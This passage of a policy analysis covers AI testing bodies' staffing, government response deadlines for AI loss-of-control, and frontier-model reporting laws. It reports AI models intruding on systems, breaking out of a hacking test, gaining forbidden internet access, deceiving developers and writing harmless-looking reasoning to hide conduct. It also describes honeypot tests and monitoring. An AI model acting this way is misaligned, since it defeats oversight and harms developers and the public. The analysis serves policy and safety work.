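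A body with no power to give orders loses a good deal when it cannot publish, because a developer might fix a problem to avoid an embarrassing report, and outside researchers can find mistakes only in methods they can read. In a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that the centre should resume publishing because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. There is still a case for some secrecy, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help attackers.

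The centre's reporting line also changed. In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, ABC News described the arrangement as an informal request to report to a White House office.

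### What CAISSI contributed in June

CAISSI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the June export-control order took it offline. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on the decision. Politico's list of the officials who discussed the government's first response includes the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, the cyber director, the head of export controls and three White House aides, but nobody from CAISSI. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, three days after the models went offline.

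A bigger staff would not obviously have changed this. A legal power to issue orders would not obviously have helped either, since the department that signed the letter was CAISSI's parent. The centre had at least some of the relevant knowledge but lacked influence with the people deciding. It is harder to say whether this made the decision worse, because CAISSI's results are not public and outsiders cannot tell if they supported Anthropic's view of the danger or the administration's.

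### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISSI, but it has more staff and better access. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director. Transformer also reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside their mid-2026 models credit UK AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISSI with none. CAISSI may have reported its findings in confidence, so these credits may overstate the difference in skill between the two bodies.

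The EU AI Office has legal authority that the other two lack. In 2025 the European Commission counted more than 125 people there, several times the estimate for CAISI, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and the office promotes AI as well as supervising it. Far fewer could run a difficult test on a new model, and the Commission's right to demand a developer's source code is of little use without people who can work out what the code does.

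### When the reviewer runs out of time

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation, under which CAISSI would evaluate the most capable models before release. The law would set a deadline. If CAISSI missed it, for want of staff or for any other reason, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, objects that such a requirement binds only in proportion to the reviewer's capacity. (Even a finished evaluation would produce only recommendations, because CAISSI could not block a release.)

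A testing body can have too few staff to carry out the reviews the law requires. As a hypothetical example, suppose it has 30 evaluators, a thorough evaluation takes 60 staff-weeks, and the law requires every model to be reviewed within 30 days. Thirty days is about 4.3 weeks, so the team has roughly 129 staff-weeks, enough for two models. If five developers each submit a model on the same day, the work comes to 300 staff-weeks. The team can evaluate two models thoroughly and let three through unexamined, or it can give each model about 26 staff-weeks, less than half of what it needs.

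The same team could have enough staff for a year's total work but too few when submissions cluster. Twenty models a year would take 1,200 staff-weeks, and 30 people working 46 weeks each supply 1,380. But if submissions came at random, about 23% of 30-day periods would bring three or more, and developers responding to rivals' releases would cluster them further. Handling five at once takes 70 evaluators, many of whom would need other work for much of the year.

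Changing what happens at the deadline is cheaper than hiring for the busiest month. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. With one extra 30-day period, the team of 30 would finish four of the five models, and it would need 70 days to finish all five. An extension would also remove the incentive, under OpenAI's version, for a developer with something to hide to submit when the reviewers are busiest.

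More evaluators cannot shorten every step. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June as a model anyone could download, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. In a 30-day window, that would leave officials eight days to read the result and decide what to do.

Some evaluations could not be completed on any schedule because, as Khan points out, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISSI would develop the measurements with the companies, using data the companies supply. Some reliance on the companies is unavoidable because the experts work there, but whoever designs the test has a large say in what counts as dangerous. Khan therefore wants CAISSI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final word on what they contain.

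### Proposals for a larger centre

At IFP's rates, 70 evaluators would cost about $32 million a year. That is more than double CAISI's budget but trivial for the federal government, and most proposals to enlarge the centre would cost much more. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written in mid-2025, is the most ambitious. Its enlarged centre would also need $155 million to $275 million to set up, partly for a secure computing facility.

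| Annual budget | Origin of the figure | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | Present work, done slightly better |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" centre | Basic evaluations and standards, with little capacity to work with industry or other countries |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for 2027 | Faster testing of frontier systems and more work on Chinese models |
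| $67–155 million | FAS | 80 to 150 technical staff, emergency assessments and safety research |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" centre | Every relevant task in the administration's AI Action Plan |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | A centre that also licenses and oversees private auditors |

The House bill authorises only $20 million because House rules kept it from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. It would also write CAISSI's duties into law, which might matter more than the extra money, since an administration can currently change them at will. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Kratsios told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources, and that Congressman Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

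Funding alone will not meet all of these needs. Khan notes that the main constraint on testing is expert staff, since running tests takes relatively little computing power. Special hiring rules let an agency recruit faster but do not close the pay gap with industry. IFP bases its cost estimate on a salary of $195,200 and expects senior researchers to need more. Many of the best candidates will come from the developers and may hope to go back, so Khan recommends cooling-off periods and rules that keep people off cases involving a former employer.

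FAS also raises a problem with equipment. Some tests require the model's weights, which a government would have to protect from foreign spies. FAS thinks a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips would be big enough, but a facility that can withstand attacks by other states takes years to plan and build. Without one, the government cannot safely host the most sensitive models itself.

### Few developers, borrowed staff and powerful friends

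One reply is that the job is small. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, few enough that the government could examine their models directly without the slow work of building a private auditing industry. This is persuasive for public releases, but much less so for models used only inside a company, which engineers can change every day. If each of the five developers in the example also had three internal versions worth testing that month, the body would face 20 models and need 280 evaluators. Khan accepts that internal deployments could increase the volume.

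CAISI can also borrow people from other agencies. It leads a taskforce on national security risks that spans more than ten federal agencies, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone* (2026). The National Security Agency knows more about hacking than any civilian tester, and Budd's letter urges CAISI and the NSA to work together. Borrowing experts could help a great deal with cyberattacks and weapons, where government already has expertise. It would help less with a model that deceives its overseers, because no agency has long experience of that.

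Borrowing staff from other agencies is also slow to arrange. Khan warns that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form, and IFP considers staff loans a piecemeal measure, insufficient for even its limited centre. In an emergency, the lending agencies would probably want their people back. Access to models does not automatically extend across government either. The agency that protects America's critical infrastructure still lacked Anthropic's first Mythos model weeks after its release.

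Private evaluators could take on some of the work, but Khan doubts that a meaningful pool of qualified auditors exists. A company that hires and pays its own auditor also has some influence over the result. British help is more promising in the short run, since CAISI and UK AISI have agreed to share research and model testing. CAISI could use a good British evaluation immediately, but it would still need staff with time to read it.

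Moving CAISSI closer to the White House addresses the weakness that became clear in June. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made, and some observers quoted by ABC News expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. UK AISI's position suggests they could be right, since its influence rests largely on personal links to the prime minister and the intelligence agencies. Critics worry that officials will soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. The British example only partly answers this concern, because UK AISI kept publishing while close to power but CAISSI mostly stopped.

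The White House had also shown in April that it would remove, within days, a director it distrusted. Staff who answer to it informally have little protection if they bring unwelcome news. Three senior people could also be a tenth or more of the centre's staff. FAS proposed a more secure arrangement, in which the law would name a director as the president's principal adviser on AI risk, with the right to put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and to convene emergency meetings of the National Security Council's committees. An official with those rights could have insisted on a hearing on 12 June.

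## Why the practical deadline can come before the legal one

Even an adviser with the right to convene the National Security Council's committees needs time to do it. Officials then have to agree on a response, lawyers draft an order, and the developer's engineers carry it out. A government can do all of this competently and still finish after the danger has become irreversible.

The claim that a state's practical last chance comes before its legal one rests on four premises:

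1. After some date, no order that the government could give would prevent the outcome.
2. A response takes time, counted from the day the government notices the danger.
3. The government's legal power to intervene lasts until that date, or nearly so.
4. The government may not notice the danger until it has less time left than its response takes.

If a response takes time and the legal power lasts, the practical deadline has to come before the legal one, because nobody can order a company to stop something before noticing it. This point is close to trivial, and it is worrying only if the gap between the deadlines is long and governments tend to notice late.

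### Counting back from the day it is too late

Let *D* be the day on which the outcome becomes irreversible. Let *R* be the response time, which covers assessing the danger, deciding, issuing an order and seeing it obeyed. The effective deadline is the last day on which the government can notice the danger and still finish in time:

effective deadline = *D* − *R*

The legal deadline is the last day the government can legally issue an order that would still affect the outcome. If the law stays in force, that order only has to leave enough time for enforcement before *D*. The practical deadline is then earlier by the time officials spend assessing and deciding.

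In a hypothetical case, a developer starts using a new model internally on day 0 and releases it to the public on day 120. The government needs 30 days to assess the danger, 20 to decide and 10 to enforce its order, a total of 60. If the outcome becomes irreversible on day 150, the government must notice the danger by day 90, although an order issued as late as day 140 would still work. If the outcome becomes irreversible on day 100, the government must notice by day 40.

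| Government notices on | Issues its order on | Developer has obeyed by | If irreversible on day 150 | If irreversible on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 100 | 50 days to spare | Just in time |
| Day 90 | Day 140 | Day 150 | Just in time | 50 days late |
| Day 120 (public release) | Day 170 | Day 180 | 30 days late | 80 days late |

A government that first notices at public release is too late in both cases, even though its legal power never lapses. With the later date of irreversibility, an order issued on the day of release would have taken effect in time, on day 130, but the government spends 50 days assessing and deciding. With the earlier date, the model is released 20 days after the last chance to stop it, so even an instant response would be useless and only earlier knowledge could have helped.

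Lenton, Rockström and colleagues use much the same arithmetic in *Climate tipping points*, where they measure urgency as the time needed to react divided by the time left to avoid a bad outcome. If the ratio is above 1, they write, "we have lost control". They thought the world would need at least 30 years to reach net zero emissions, while the time left to prevent tipping might already have shrunk towards zero. In the invented case with irreversibility on day 150, the ratio reaches 1 on day 90 and 2 on the day of release.

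### How long a response takes

The 60 days are a guess, and real response times vary widely with the kind of action. Writing a new US federal rule is especially slow, and Mark and Scher (2025) trace the steps in *Governing AI R&D*. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a significant rule before publication. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or 180 for some complex rules, and a final review can take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, or 360 for a complex rule, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. Approval for even a standard questionnaire to ten or more companies can take up to 208 days.

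A government would normally write its rules in advance, so these delays matter most when a danger falls outside the existing rules. In the invented case, if the government needed a new rule that took 240 days to write, it would have to notice the danger 90 days before the developer began using the model.

A direct order is far quicker. Anthropic received one in June and obeyed it within an evening. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

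Assessment can be fast too, once testers have the model. Xander Davies of UK AISI, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), said that the institute's team developed a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 within a few hours of getting access. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for tasks in which the model took several harmful steps with software tools. The Commerce Department's centre finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release. Testers can report a serious flaw as soon as they find one, but they have to keep looking if they want to rule such flaws out. An estimate of thirty days may therefore be too long for a danger that is easy to demonstrate and too short for an ambiguous one.

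### Whether the law covers the right period

The invented case assumes that officials could lawfully intervene from day 0. Mark and Scher, writing nine months before the order to Anthropic, thought that no American agency had general authority to restrict frontier models, though some could regulate particular uses, as the Federal Aviation Administration could for AI in aircraft. They expected courts to require explicit permission from Congress for a policy of such economic importance. If they are right, a court might strike down an order against an internal model, and the argument overstates what officials can legally do.

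Some proposed powers would begin only when a company wants to release a model. Suppose that happens on day 120. If the outcome becomes irreversible on day 150, officials who noticed the danger early could prepare an order and issue it on the day of release. If it becomes irreversible on day 100, they would have no lawful way to act in time, even if they had known about the danger from the beginning. Better information would then help only if the developer listened to a warning.

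### Whether governments notice late

Governments have reason to expect late warnings about internal models. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders do little to check. Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Kwon and Casper point out that the federal Risk Evaluation Act directs testers to look for scheming and loss of control. These risks are most likely to appear in internal models, which the bill has trouble covering.

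The intrusions of 2026 support the premise to varying degrees. Anthropic took at least six months to discover January's intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6, longer than the whole 150-day period in the invented case. But Hugging Face announced its break-in three days after the attack ended, though it did not know whose models were responsible. An outside victim who notices an intrusion can greatly shorten the delay. If a model quietly altered its developer's training code, there would be no outside victim to notice, so governments should expect to hear about that kind of danger especially late.

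### Faster progress with the same response time

If AI research speeds up by half and everything inside the company happens proportionally sooner, the outcome that would have become irreversible on day 150 does so on day 100, as in the harder version of the invented case. If research runs at twice the original speed, *D* falls to day 75 and the government must notice by day 15. Doubling the pace cuts the time for noticing by five-sixths because the response still takes 60 days. At two and a half times the original speed, the government must notice by day 0, and at any higher speed it must recognise the danger before anyone uses the model.

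These multiples are plausible. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does more of the work. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

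*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a white paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), considers what might follow if AI systems automated AI research. Its authors include the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that in one of the paper's scenarios, a year's advances take only weeks. If they took six weeks, the 150 days would shrink to about 17, and the deadline for noticing would fall 43 days before internal use began.

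Chan and colleagues consider such an explosion far from certain. Olson reports that they name several things that could prevent it, including shortages of computing power, diminishing returns and training runs that take a long time whoever designs them. The assumption of proportional speed is also crude, because how quickly a model could copy itself to other machines depends on the developer's security as well as on the pace of research. Governments can also use AI to speed up their own assessments. But better models don't shorten a 60-day comment period, and officials still have to meet, argue and take responsibility for their decisions.

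### No deadline without a set of means

Critics of Kokotajlo's post object that a point of no return, unlike an AI takeover, exists only relative to a set of interventions. A strong net can catch a falling ball later in its fall than a flimsy one can, so the moment the ball becomes uncatchable depends on which net is available.

This is correct, and Kokotajlo partly anticipated it by defining the point of no return for a particular "we". For a government, effective leverage is defined by the information, staff and procedures it actually has. Both terms of the formula depend on these. A telephone call has a shorter response time than a court order, and a government that could find and delete stray copies of a model would have a later *D* than one that could only switch off the original.

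Climate research shows that a date can depend on assumptions and still be useful. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues calculated the last year in which governments could start cutting emissions and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees in 2100. If the share of renewable energy then grew by 2 percentage points a year, the deadline was 2035. Growth of 5 points a year moved it to 2045. Tolerating only a 5% risk of failure brought it forward to 2022. These dates span more than two decades, but a minister could use them to see how each choice changes the deadline.

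No comparable model exists for a loss of control over AI, so nobody can put real dates into the formula with much confidence. But a government can still use it to work out how quickly it would need to respond. If it expects to learn of a danger at public release, on day 120, and fears the situation will become irreversible on day 150, it must respond within 30 days. If its response takes 60 days, it needs to save about 30 by responding faster or learning of the danger earlier.

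### Influence that fades by degrees

Another objection to the idea of a deadline is that governments rarely lose influence on a single day. Climate researchers have had the same dispute about tipping points. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that the idea oversimplifies complex systems and conveys urgency without giving people a meaningful basis for action. A deadline can also mislead a government into relaxing while the date is far off and giving up once it has passed.

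Dahl's subtraction handles this better than a single date does, because effective leverage is a difference in probabilities and can fall gradually. Suppose officials think days 100 and 150 are equally likely dates of irreversibility, a response takes 60 days and always works if it finishes in time, and nothing else would avert the danger. Their leverage is 1 if they notice the danger by day 40, 0.5 if they notice it between days 41 and 90, and zero after that. With many possible dates, leverage would fall in smaller steps. The "deadline" is the day on which leverage drops below a chosen level, just as the climate date depends on the risk a minister will accept.

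Leverage could also decline without a fixed date. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be a malfunction, which might happen even if researchers had solved how to align AI with human aims. If the chance of a trigger were 1% a day, each day of delay would lower a government's chance of responding in time. A government that noticed on the first day of vulnerability would finish in time in only 55% of cases if its response took 60 days, and in 74% if it took 30.

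A late response can also limit damage, even if it can no longer prevent it. Lenton and colleagues think people may still be able to slow the harm after a climate tipping point. Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly proposes preparing to contain and neutralise AI systems that have already escaped control, and building infrastructure and institutions that could withstand them. This objection weakens the claim but does not refute it, because a government's chances of success can still drop steeply while its legal powers stay the same.

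### Why emergencies help only some of the time

The most serious practical objection to the argument is that response times shrink in emergencies. If the government in the invented case could respond in one day, as American officials did in June, it would have until day 149 to notice a danger that became irreversible on day 150. Noticing it at public release would leave plenty of time. But if the danger became irreversible on day 100, a government that noticed it at public release would still be 21 days too late, because responding faster doesn't help it notice sooner.

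American agencies can also speed up rulemaking by skipping public comment if they have "good cause". Mark and Scher cite a 2012 survey by congressional auditors that found agencies had issued about a third of rules without notice. After the attacks of September 2001, aviation officials used this exception to keep people they considered security risks from holding pilots' licences, and a court upheld that use. But judges read the exception narrowly. One judge blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport during the COVID-19 pandemic partly because the health agency had misused the exception.

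A government also has to recognise that it is in an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior American security officials during an enormous cyberattack. The organisers did not reveal that rogue AI agents had caused it until the second half, set about a week later. Before that, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought the agents had by then spread so widely that an effective response might be nearly impossible. The organisers chose the one-week delay, so the exercises can't show how long attribution would really take. They do suggest that skipping the assessment to save time could lead a government to pursue the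 wrong culprit.

Participants in the same exercises wanted a detailed plan before any crisis, and thought the United States had not done the work needed to write one. Chatham House warns that improvising the whole response to an AI crisis would probably take too long, and recommends that international institutions prepare measures in advance. Kornbluh proposes that Congress write default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline, as it once did for hazardous waste. Such rules would reduce the time spent deciding, but someone would still have to notice the problem.

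Governments have often acted quickly only after a disaster. Mark and Scher cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which the United States created in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. Aviation could recover from that collision, but if the first unmistakable sign of an AI emergency is an irreversible event, even a fast response will be too late.

### When the law runs out first

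The legal deadline can also come first. Suppose that in the invented case the statute expires on day 60, but the developer would still agree to stop if officials asked, and the whole process, including assessment, would take 40 days. If the outcome becomes irreversible on day 150, the government can notice the problem as late as day 110, 50 days after its legal power ended, and still prevent the outcome. Most of the powers in the Defense Production Act, for example, lapse unless Congress renews them. A court could also remove the legal power first by blocking an order that the developer was willing to follow anyway.

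The June dispute ended in a mild version of this. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce withdrew its controls. But Anthropic's promises to the government remained, and it had a reason to keep them because Commerce could still write another letter. If Congress or a court removed that power altogether, the government's informal influence might not last much longer.

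UK AISI has no power to order anything, so it has no legal deadline to compare with the practical one. Its influence ends when developers stop listening or when it is too late for them to act.

### Conditions for the claim

A government can miss its practical deadline while the law still lets it give the order that would have worked earlier. This happens when it notices the danger too late to complete its response by *D*. It is most plausible for a model that gains dangerous abilities during internal use and could copy itself to other machines, because the danger could develop out of sight and quickly become irreversible.

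The claim is much weaker where customers can see the problem and the developer can reverse it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable at any time because it had not published the weights, so in June the practical and legal deadlines were close together.

Everybody might see an economy gradually becoming dependent on AI, but the government could need years to replace the systems the economy relied on. That long response time would make the practical deadline come early, and better information about developers' internal models would do little to move that deadline.

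The 2026 cases suggest that when a danger is hidden, detecting it is the larger part of the problem. Anthropic took at least six months to discover one intrusion by its own model, but only hours to obey a government order. Part of the delay in discovering the intrusion was avoidable, because nobody was searching the records for most of that time.

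## How much time reporting duties can buy

A reporting mandate legally requires developers to tell a public authority about models, risks or incidents. It can make a company search its records regularly and pass on what it finds. Officials can then start responding earlier, though the response still takes as long as before.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to collect, every quarter, the training-run reports that President Biden's 2023 order required, including reports on runs planned for the next six months. Officials would have heard about some models before they existed, although they couldn't have learned much from a report on a planned run about what the finished model would do. The order was revoked in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

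### Who has to report what

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summary is due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

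Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The term covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, if any of these leads to injury or death. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. A model deceiving its developer to get around the company's controls counts too, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

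Only the deception rule can apply before anyone suffers harm. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, calls the rule a world first and gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards are working. But the rule excludes tests designed to provoke deception, which are probably where developers see it most often.

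New York's RAISE Act borrows most of these definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike California's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires a new state office's agreement for any schedule other than quarterly summaries. The office can also write rules that require further reports.

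The EU's Code of Practice requires more disclosure about how companies use their models. Delaney and colleagues explain that signatories must tell the EU AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or test other models. Signatories must also justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable. But it is uncertain how far these duties apply to models that a company uses only internally.

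Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive incident reports and license private "independent verification organizations" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The July text would require developers to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, and it would override some state laws. Hashim and colleagues reported in December that Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and still relies on private verifiers.

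| Duty | Regular reports | Deadline for incidents | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
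| EU Code of Practice (for signatories) | Reports on models, their uses and safeguards | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | EU AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (July text, proposed) | Yearly audits of larger developers | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

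The state laws might not have covered the intrusions of 2026. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. Only the deception rule could still have applied, and lawyers could argue for weeks about whether a model that breaks out of a hacking test has deceived its developer. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably have covered more of the intrusions, since breaking out of a test looks like a loss of control.

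### What a useful report would contain

A deadline is of little use if the report is empty. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. The act also gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the full assessment behind a summary. A company that has never tested for a danger can leave it out of its summary without breaking the reporting rule.

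In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a standard report that would satisfy the Californian, New York and EU rules at once. It covers the risk that a model misbehaves on its own initiative and the risk that an employee or contractor misuses or steals it. Either could lead to sabotage of the company's research, a catastrophic attack, or a copy of the weights outside the company's control.

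For each threat, the company would assess means, motive and opportunity. A model has the means if it can cause the harm and hide what it does. As evidence of this, the company would report what share of real engineering tasks in its own code the model can complete, and whether the model can tell when someone is testing it. Evidence of motive would come from "honeypot" tests, which give a model an apparently unwatched chance to act against its developer, and from a log of actual misbehaviour. Opportunity depends on what the model is allowed to do and how well the company monitors it.

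These arguments don't hold up equally well over time. A company can say today that its model is too weak to cause a disaster, but the next one may not be. Monitoring may fail in unexpected ways, so the company has to keep attacking its own controls to check that they work. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect the model's motives to matter most in the long run, but these are hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

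The proposal gives the example of Anthropic, which at least twice accidentally trained models against their written reasoning. This can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it is doing. The affected models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Officials reading a safety report on either model would need to know this before trusting any conclusion drawn from the model's written reasoning.

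A company would also have to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence, which would help an official who has only the company's account to work from. The safety standard is the weaker part of the proposal, because the company need only argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. The standard therefore loosens as public models become more dangerous.

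### A report every 90 days

In the invented example, a response takes 60 days. Officials must therefore notice the danger by day 90 in the slower case, where the outcome becomes irreversible on day 150, and by day 40 in the faster case, where it becomes irreversible on day 100.

Now suppose the developer must report every 90 days, and its first report after internal use begins is equally likely to arrive on any of the next 90 days. Suppose too that the danger exists from the start and the report describes it clearly. The report always arrives in time in the slower case, but in the faster case only 40 of the 90 possible dates are early enough, which gives a 44% chance that it arrives in time.

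On average the report arrives around day 45, which is 75 days before the public release. More generally, if *T* is the number of days between reports and *D* − *R* is again the effective deadline, then:

chance of notice in time = (*D* − *R*) / *T*, up to a maximum of 1

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Arrangement | Chance in the slower case (irreversible on day 150) | Chance in the faster case (irreversible on day 100) |
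|---|---|---|
| Report every 90 days | 100% | 44% |
| Report every 30 days | 100% | 100% |
| Report once a year | 25% | 11% |
| Every 90 days, with a response time of 30 days | 100% | 78% |
| Every 90 days, but the first office takes 10 days to pass the report on | 89% | 33% |
| Every 90 days, but only half of reports make the danger clear | 50% | 22% |
| Every 90 days, but the danger first appears on day 30 | 67% | 11% |

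Monthly reports look very good here only because that row assumes that every report is clear and that the danger is present from the start. A monthly report that never mentions the danger gives the government no extra time. The last row may be the most realistic, since engineers keep changing internal models after they start using them. A company could file an accurate report on day 29 and not have to report again until day 119.

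The developer may also be able to choose when its reports fall due. If it starts using a new model the day after filing a report, the next report arrives on about day 90, which is just in time in the slower case and 50 days late in the faster one. New York's office could refuse a schedule that made this easier, but it has no authority over when a company starts using a model.

If AI research doubles in speed, officials must notice by day 15, and a report every 90 days gives them a 17% chance of doing so. The interval between reports would have to shrink as the technology speeds up, and neither state law shortens it automatically.

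### Reports set off by an event

Delaney and colleagues therefore want certain events to trigger reports, in addition to a regular schedule. A company would have to file a new report within 14 days if it began using a model internally that is riskier than anything it has released, or if new evidence undermined its earlier argument for safety. Small changes, such as fixing a bug or adding one tool, would not require one. A quarterly report would catch cases where many small changes added up to a large one.

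In the faster case, a report on day 14 leaves officials 26 days to spare. But the report is the company's argument that the model is safe, so officials would notice the danger only if they found the flaw in that argument or the company admitted that it had no such argument. If research moved at double speed, they would have one day to notice it.

Incident reports are easier to interpret because something has already gone wrong, but the filing period starts only when the company discovers the incident. A company that used all the time allowed would have to discover the incident by day 25 under California's rule, or by day 37 under New York's, for notice to reach officials by day 40. Under a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, which PYMNTS reports would allow seven days, it would have to do so by day 33.

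California's and New York's reporting deadlines differ by 12 days, which is small compared with the time it can take to discover an incident. Anthropic announced the three intrusions it found in July six days after recognising them, well within California's 15 days. New York's rule, had it applied, would have brought the news forward by about three days, but it could not have shortened the months it took Anthropic to discover January's intrusion.

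New York's wording might have mattered more in OpenAI's case, where a team saw the forbidden internet access in May but the company's leaders missed its significance. Under California's law, OpenAI could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline can also run from the point when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If the episode counted as a critical safety incident, a court could decide that the team's knowledge was enough to start the deadline running.

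A missing report is also easier to spot if it was due on a known date. Officials know the next morning if a company hasn't filed its quarterly summary and can ask why, whereas an unreported incident looks the same to them as no incident. A dishonest company would probably file its summary on time and leave out the awkward part, but that would be a misleading statement, which is a separate violation in both states.

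### When silence pays

A company that knows about a danger may gain by keeping quiet, for instance because it avoids a delayed launch. A fine deters it only if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities find out and impose the fine, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from silence.

Suppose a report would cost the company $20 million in delayed sales, which is about two weeks' revenue for the smallest developer that California can fine under SB 53. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the company would save money by not reporting even if the authorities were certain to find out. If it hid one incident and then filed four misleading summaries, a court might count five violations and could impose at most $5 million in California and $13 million in New York.

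The fines in the EU's AI Act are much larger. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or €1.2 billion, so even a 2% chance of that fine would outweigh a gain of €20 million. But 3% of turnover is only about 11 days' revenue. If an honest report would cost a company a whole quarter's sales, even the maximum EU fine would not deter it from reporting dishonestly.

Under both states' acts, a company with revenue below $500 million also faces no fine for failing to report incidents, though it is required to report them, even if it has raised billions from investors. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would partly address this by also counting a company's AI spending when deciding which duties apply.

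Besides being fined, a developer caught staying silent might lose customers, be sued by injured people, or get another export-control letter from the Commerce Department. These losses make *F* larger, perhaps much larger than any state fine. But if officials respond to an honest report by taking a product off the market, they also make *G* larger, since silence would have kept it on sale. SB 53 removes one reason to keep quiet because it creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener points out, but California can't guarantee how the federal government will respond to a report.

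American aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. A comparable promise to AI developers would reduce what they gain by staying silent, without raising any fine. It would have to exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, because otherwise a company could take any risk and avoid penalties by reporting it.

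A larger fine for failing to report known dangers does nothing about dangers the company hasn't found. It might even make some managers less willing to look for them, unless the law also punishes a failure to search.

### Employees who speak up

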